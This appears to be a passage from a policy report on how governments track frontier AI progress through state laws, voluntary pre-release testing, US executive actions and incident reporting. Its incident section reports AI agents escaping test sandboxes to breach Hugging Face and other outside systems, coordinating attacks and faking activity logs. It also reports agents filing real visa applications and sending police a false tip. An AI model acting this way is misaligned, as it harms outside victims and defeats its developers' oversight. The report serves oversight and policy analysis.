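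### A much stronger model with no release date

Suppose a large developer starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 February 2027. The run ends in April, and on 1 May staff begin to use the model for AI research. It is much stronger than anything on sale, and the company has no plans to release it.

| Authority | What it would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | That a very large model is in training, if the developer accepts that the Act covers it | By mid-February |
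| EU AI Office | The model's test results, risks and safeguards, in a model report | Before release, so perhaps never |
| Cal OES | A summary of the risks from internal use, if the developer has assessed them | By the end of July on a three-month schedule |
| New York | Probably much the same as California | On a similar schedule |
| Illinois | Whether the developer follows its safety protocols, through an audit | From 2028 |
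| US federal government | Nothing on a fixed schedule | When it investigates or the company volunteers |

The EU could learn of the model first, but its right to be told is the most open to dispute. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the Commission could dispute a developer's use of the exemption.

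Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, told AFP that the current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. The Commission replied that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend. Even on the Commission's reading, it can act only after something goes wrong. In this example the model works as intended and speeds up the company's research, so the Commission would have a weak case for demanding information.

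California has a firmer legal basis because SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a company's framework must explain its safeguards before the company uses a frontier model extensively in-house, and must address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. However, a quarterly summary may not come due while a model is still only in internal use. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If the due dates fell at random, the chance of one falling in that period would be slightly less than even (42 days in 91). About two summaries would have come due during GPT-4's six months of internal use.

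Cal OES would also learn about danger rather than ability. In its summary, a company might state that it found no catastrophic risk because its monitoring was good. Even if the model had passed the eight-hour milestone, the law would not require the company to mention it. An official who relied on these reports would record the milestone too late, perhaps by many months, and would underestimate how soon the next model would arrive.

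California may close part of this gap. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations, published on 18 November, for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters, the advisers also want developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state could then see the model's effect on research even if the company considered the model safe. None of this was law when legislators returned to Sacramento in December, shortly before the end of Newsom's term.

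### Objections about burden and conflicting rules

Companies have objected less to publishing safety documents than to having to publish different ones for every state. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The federal government has a similar complaint, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which describes it as worried about a chilling effect on AI development and actively opposed to state rules for frontier models.

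The complaint about burden is weak for SB 53. A company can put the required information in the system card it would publish anyway, the quarterly filing only summarises assessments, and developers with revenue of $500 million or less face much lighter duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Illinois's audits will cost more, but the cost should be small compared with that of training a frontier model.

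The complaint about conflicting rules was stronger in 2025 than it is now. New York rewrote its law to match California's within months, and Dunne sees the three state laws as apparently coordinated. SB 53 overrides any newer city or county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents in place of the state's own. But California still allows 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York allows 72 hours, and Newsom's advisers would shorten California's limit to 48 hours. If each state keeps strengthening its law separately, companies will have a better argument for a single national law.

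ARI, the group behind the quarterly reporting scheme, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law modelled on SB 53 would do too little because transparency alone is insufficient. For an official tracking progress, what the law makes companies report matters more than whether it is a state or federal law. A federal copy of SB 53 would give the federal government the summaries, but companies would still decide when to assess an internal model and could leave out what it can do.

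## Voluntary access, briefings and the protection of shared information

Officials can ask for access to a model even where no law entitles them to it. The developer may let government staff test the model or brief them on its own findings, and it can usually stop at any time. What officials learn depends on the terms they negotiate and how much the developer trusts them.

### What the terms decide

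Government testers who receive a model two days before release, through the same interface that customers will use, have pre-release access but will learn little that the public does not learn the same week. If they received the model six weeks earlier with its safeguards removed, they could find out what it can do and warn other departments in time.

When testing starts early, the developer may still be improving the model, so the tests may understate what the final version can do. Officials therefore need to agree with the developer on which version to test, as well as when. Results from a near-final version apply to the product that goes on sale, but the version that the company's own staff use is a better guide to how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

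If a model's safeguards make it refuse to write attack code, testers cannot tell whether it could have written it. The best agreements would therefore give testers a version without safeguards, to measure the model's capability, and a version with them, to measure what customers could get out of it.

The terms also settle who may see the results. The official who estimates milestone dates may work in a different department from the testers, so the agreement has to allow for that. A company might let an employment ministry see a model's time horizon but not its scores on cyberattack tests.

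### The American agreements

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) traces the American approach to 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) their major new models before and after public release. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the testing centre later called CAISI. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

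In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI test their models. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which puts CAISI in charge of assessing models for national security. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers never released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot delay or block a release.

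A few weeks later, the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. CAISI also had to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. It kept testing models for the government, but outside forecasters could no longer use the results.

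### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, and Trump called off its signing in May. The final text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model does well enough on it to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can:

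- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- choose, together with the government, which partners get early access.

The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licence or any other mandatory approval for new models.

Two details limit the framework's value for tracking progress. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that automates much of AI research but is unremarkable at hacking would fall outside the framework. The review also can't begin more than 30 days before a model's release to partners. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026 after six weeks of internal use. A full 30-day review would have begun on 8 March, twelve days after that use started. OpenAI used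 GPT-4 internally for about six months, so the same window would have left the government unaware of the model for about five months.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August.

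Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's terms, as described by people who attended the briefings. The framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download their weights. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

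That preference makes the results more accurate but gives governments less warning. Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model if testers find something dangerous after release, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an early test is more useful for an open model. But anyone can test an open model once it is released, so governments depend less on its developer for information.

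Fortune (2026) reported two days later that companies outside the briefings did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers might therefore have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, so silence about a model could mean that it passed, did badly or was never submitted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

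### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

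The reports go to the board, and the published terms do not require companies to send them to the government. The Accord also has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as reported in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The Accord may still help officials indirectly, because if companies monitor capabilities during training and keep records for an auditor, officials can ask for documents that might not otherwise exist. The text also leaves open turning the commitments into law.

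The federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends on about 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The three subjects do not include forecasting progress. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the Accord.

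Members of the task force later met representatives of the six companies and set dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have controls that meet a minimum standard, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. An official could use these dates to ask each company for its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and whether the government may see the findings, though the Accord does not commit companies to answer.

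### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI also tests models by agreement, and has routinely done so before release. Levi and colleagues consider Britain's role in testing more institutionalised than America's. But in September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

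The effect on access varied between developers. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model.

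On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about it. The reversal is therefore less certain than the request, which an official had confirmed.

Even a short-lived rule of this kind could leave British testers no time with a model before release, if the American review took the full 30 days and the company released the model as soon as it ended. The company could avoid this only by delaying its launch. Washington can also impose restrictions rather than request them, and earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A government that relies on American developers therefore needs the consent of both Washington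 and the company, and should find out which of them is responsible when a model does not arrive.

### The independence of CAISI's staff

In April the White House removed the American testing centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. The Next Web cites reports that he was removed because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since acted as director.

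On 12 October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that, according to a White House official, poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the full Associated Press report, describes critics' fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argued that the move could bring more prominence and perhaps more money to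 the centre, whose budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's.

The AP's sources did not describe the White House changing any findings. But outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change, since the centre no longer publishes its assessments. The arrangement could also make companies less open. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A developer might speak less freely to technical staff if it thought their notes would reach people who decide on contracts and sanctions.

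### Trade secrets, leaks and competition law

Unreleased models and their test results are both worth stealing. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked results can direct competitors or malicious actors to lines of research they would not otherwise have thought promising. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models could become a target for attackers. Access logs and secure storage reduce this risk, as does requesting only the information officials need. For example, officials who need only a model's time horizon do not need a copy of its weights on a government server.

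The June order subjects access to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Some companies may need permission from their partners before they can agree to it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) advises developers to check whether their contracts with partners restrict such access. Developers should ideally resolve any restrictions well before a launch, because renegotiating a contract could take most of a 30-day window.

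Companies also worry that journalists or competitors could obtain the information through public-records laws. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and shares it under an assurance of privacy. An official who wants a frank briefing should therefore give that assurance in writing beforehand. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information received in confidence. It also exempts information whose release would harm commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

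Under competition law, rival companies that told each other their release dates or prices could be accused of collusion, even if they did it to improve safety. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement designed to avoid this problem. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may share only information on vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. Training schedules and commercial plans fall outside these categories, so a government that wants them should ask each company separately and not pass one company's answers to another.

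Limits on how officials use shared information are as important as limits on who can see it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if voluntary exchanges expose them to reporting duties or penalties. But a government cannot promise to ignore everything it hears. A workable agreement might bar officials from using a briefing to penalise a company for late paperwork, but still let them act on an immediate danger.

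### Sharing between countries

A government that learns something from a developer has to decide whether to tell its allies. Thurnherr considered this decision for the network of national AI safety institutes that formed in 2024, and suggested asking whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share with the whole network |
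|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Capability forecasts and risk estimates | Access to a model before release |
| Software for running tests | Detailed test methods | Test results before release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after release | Weights, private datasets and other proprietary information |
| Lessons about running an institute | Unfinished research on safety and testing | Reports of cyber incidents at developers |

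Information in the right-hand column might still go to a few trusted allies. Thurnherr mainly worries that companies would stop cooperating with an institute that shared too widely, which matters most while the institute cannot compel them to cooperate. She expects the balance to change if governments gain that power.

Governments can use forecasts to warn allies without sharing the evidence behind the warning. If British officials put the chance of reaching the eight-hour milestone by the end of 2027 at 60%, they could tell Canada the figure and their general reasons without revealing any company's test score. However, if the figure rose from 60% to 90% in a week, Canadian officials would guess that someone had tested a much stronger model. British officials could reduce this problem by rounding their forecasts and sharing them on a fixed schedule, but allies would then receive some warnings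 late.

Secrecy between governments also has drawbacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts in an essay on preparing for advanced AI that a government may want to stay vague about new capabilities for a while to gain time to respond. But it warns that too much secrecy risks mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. An ally that is told nothing may assume the worst about American capabilities, or may plan as if nothing had changed.

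### What governments can offer in return

Companies are more likely to volunteer information if they get something useful in return. According to CSET, the most obvious offer is threat intelligence, such as warnings about who is trying to steal model weights and how. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company can find out, although they may have to withhold details that would reveal their sources. Agencies can also share what they have learned from protecting their own facilities. CSET thinks securing model weights against attack by a foreign state could take years, so developers have good reason to want this help early.

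Governments can also run tests that companies cannot, because some of the data needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon is classified. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The company got answers it could not have obtained alone, and the government learned about the models from the same tests.

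The June order adds a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Morrison Foerster says companies that take part in the order's framework may also gain credibility with security agencies and a say in who the trusted partners are. Levi and colleagues point out that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, even though the order does not penalize them. These incentives could bring in more companies, but a developer that joins mainly to protect its contracts may supply only what the agreement specifies.

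### How far to rely on voluntary candour

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they can cover things nobody thought to put in a law. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on a novel capability or on early findings from its own tests. Suppose engineers notice halfway through training that a model is unusually good at AI research. California's law would not require a report unless the company had assessed the model as part of its work on catastrophic risk, but the company could phone officials the same week. People also say more when they do not expect a penalty. The Forum represents developers and has an interest in favouring voluntary arrangements, but CAISI's 40 evaluations show that voluntary access can produce real tests. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and responsibility, which suggests that at least one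 developer sees some benefit in being tested.

The argument against voluntary access is that a company has the least reason to be candid when officials most need the information. A company has little to lose by sharing a model that is about to go on sale, but much more if the model would reveal a secret lead over competitors or if testers might find something that delayed its release. The Next Web observes that a developer could find dangerous capabilities in its model, decline to submit it and lawfully release it. The government's main leverage is the threat of legislation, and the administration's preference for light regulation weakens that threat.

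No developer is confirmed to have hidden a dangerous model from the US government, but this is weak reassurance because nobody has to disclose whether a company took part in a review. The clearest refusal on record, over Mythos 5.1, appears to have followed a request from Washington, so it is better evidence of how governments can obstruct each other than of how companies behave on their own.

A more basic problem is that most of these arrangements depend on a planned release. The 30-day window would never begin for a model with no release date, like the one in the earlier example. Officials could ask developers to agree to provide access once staff start using a model extensively for research, whether or not the company plans to release it. They could also ask developers to state briefly in writing each quarter whether they have such a model. A company could still refuse, but officials would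 then have a record of the refusal, which they could interpret more easily than silence.

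## Incident reports as evidence of what AI systems can do

A model with no release date may never go through a government review, but officials can still learn about it if it causes an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. The study found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The main reporting laws define incidents much more narrowly than the paper does, so officials got most of their information about incidents in 2026 through other channels.

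### What an incident can reveal

A benchmark covers only the tasks its designers thought to include, under conditions they chose. An incident can show what a model does outside those conditions. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. The incident showed that hundreds of agents could work together against a real company's defences, which a score on a hacking test would not have shown.

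An incident report can also reveal that an unreleased model exists. OpenAI's account of the breach mentioned a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best-known model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one of the models involved in similar intrusions, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, was an internal research model. Outsiders would otherwise have had little reason to ask about either model.

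An incident shows that a system did something once, but not how reliably it can do it. Anthropic found three intrusions after reviewing more than 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests, or about one in 47,000. That rate is a poor measure of ability, because a model in a properly sealed test had no opportunity to reach an outside system. Officials also cannot tell from an incident whether a model has reached the eight-hour milestone, since nobody has measured how long a skilled person would need for the same work. But an incident can give them a reason to ask the developer for an estimate of that time, the number of failed attempts and the amount of human help, and then to request a proper test.

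Some incidents are better evidence of poor supervision than of new abilities. In 2026 an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Models could already fill in web forms, but the episode showed that this one would continue a task when it should have stopped, and that the company did not notice for weeks.

### Definitions and deadlines

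California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets fixed reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Much the same as California, since the amendment of March 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model |
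| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Start of the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
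| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |

Deception is the only part of California's definition that does not require actual harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The version in FindLaw excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

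None of the three reporting periods starts when the incident happens, so a company that takes six months to notice an incident and reports it the next day has met every deadline. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a company could argue that it discovered an incident only after tracing the cause, not when it first saw something odd. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, a report must give the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Officials should ask for both dates, because the gap between them shows how well the company monitors its models.

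A case from Philadelphia shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that, according to police, Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told them on 7 October. If the tip had been a reportable incident, the nine days from discovery to notice would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. A 15-day limit that started with the event would have expired on 2 August, eight weeks before Anthropic found the tip.

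### Seven cases from 2026

The table gives each case's dates, as far as they are clear, and shows whether the case met California's definition. New York's reporting duty had not yet taken effect.

| Case | Event | Company learned | Company told those affected | First made public | Within SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | No |
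| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | Reuters, September | No |
| Google's Gemini enters outside systems in tests | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Google confirmed it in September | Probably not |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | After Hugging Face had found the breach itself | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | No, according to Cal OES |
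| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police and Anthropic, 9 October | Probably not |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | State Department, 9 October | Probably not |

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Australia waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach and that Google took about four months to confirm the Gemini intrusions. Its author, who co-founded a security company, counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true total is over 80. His business benefits from concern about such incidents, so the higher figure needs independent support.

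Companies often found incidents late because they had not looked for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions that the company found by searching old test records, and encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company later searched records of other tests and found the visa applications and the police tip. The company judged that the cases from this second search had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police confirmed that a spam filter had stopped the tip before it reached investigators, but called the delay "unacceptable", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

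A victim can also detect an intrusion without knowing that an AI system caused it or whose system it was. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside review led by METR covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it could not establish what OpenAI had known before then.

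Some incidents become public without the developer's help. UK AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Transluce, a research organisation, found that agents it thought were linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to attack the US Department of Education's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

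The number of known incidents rose sharply in the second half of 2026, but the rise is not a reliable measure of how fast models improved, because companies had started searching for incidents and each disclosure prompted more searches. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that other developers might have had such failures without disclosing them. Google and Meta reported incidents within three months.

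### Why the cases fell outside the law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The main reason is that nobody died or was physically injured, but the breach also fell far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The other six cases involved no known injuries either. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover Anthropic's intrusions or the German case.

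The provision on deception makes the Hugging Face case less clear than Snow's answer suggests. The law's exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, although KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR's review, published 16 days after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could reasonably ask whether this was deception that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local only that the law does not require every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reported.

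The EU's rules fit this case better, because the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September. The brief criticises the EU for not requiring an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The Medicare breach might also count if it was serious enough, though it happened outside the EU. The visa applications and the police tip almost certainly would not count.

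GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. This is partly intentional, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Beginning in 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised annual totals. The total could be zero even in a year when developers had incidents, since the best-known incident of 2026, for example, would not be counted.

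### The October demand for reports

CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September that no general federal law required American developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule protects shareholders, but a model's alarming behaviour in a test may not affect the share price.

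On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force under Jay Clayton, said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty and "not optional". Anthropic had contacted the task force that day about incidents found in late September, according to the statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But the statement named no penalty and did not explain how the government would check compliance, UA.News reports in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios.

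Over the following week, the administration began planning a reporting system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that on 15 October the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, to design it. Stan reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. On 17 October Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. None of these steps set a deadline or a penalty, so a company that ignored the demand would be more likely to anger the administration than to be fined.

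NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The definition doesn't require death or injury, and it covers training, testing and internal use, so all seven cases would probably qualify. NIST also defines near misses, and companies may report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and an NSA centre after meeting their legal duties. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why. Officials need that information to judge what a model can do, but the practices are voluntary.

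Congress could make a similar definition binding by passing the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act has four triggers for a report, and three require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test for deception, and loss of control. The loss-of-control trigger might have covered the Hugging Face breach.

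### Over-reporting, liability and safe harbours

Developers worry that broad definitions of an incident would send officials too many trivial reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that these would hide the serious cases and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. It prefers voluntary reporting of near misses. GovAI would instead require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.

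GovAI has the better case if the goal is to track progress. A failed escape from a test environment may reveal as much about a model's ability as a successful one, and in most of the 2026 cases, voluntary channels did not promptly inform those affected. The volume of reports is a problem for an agency with few staff, but different deadlines for different kinds of incident could reduce that problem. Companies could report within days any case in which a model reached an outside system or got past its containment, and list lesser near misses once a quarter.

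The Forum also objects to short deadlines because a company may not yet know what caused the incident. That is a reason to require less information in the first report. SB 53 already lets companies amend a report later, and the EU Code separates the first notice from later, fuller reports.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. A report may give a victim evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator grounds for a fine. Clayton told developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible". That is a reasonable rule for compensating victims, but when the reporting deadline runs from discovery, it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, since a company that never finds one can't miss the deadline. Anthropic found the police tip by searching its own records, and the police and the White House then criticized it publicly. A company that never searched would have avoided that criticism.

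Legal protection for companies that report incidents, known as a safe harbour, would reduce this problem. Kolt and colleagues suggested that regulation could shield developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends pilots to encourage early and candid reports. The protection would have to be narrow, because a safe harbour that also blocked claims by victims would leave Hugging Face to pay for OpenAI's mistake. A regulator could waive fines for a company that reported an incident within 72 hours of finding it, but the company would still have to compensate those it harmed and would lose the protection if it hid or destroyed records.

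A safe harbour would not help if a company kept no logs or never read them. GovAI would therefore specify what data developers must preserve, and a law could go further by requiring regular searches of those records. Even then, a developer has no logs to search when someone downloads its open model and runs it on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Officials would be more likely to hear about such an attack from its victims than from the model's developer.

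## What companies' reports about their own progress can and cannot show

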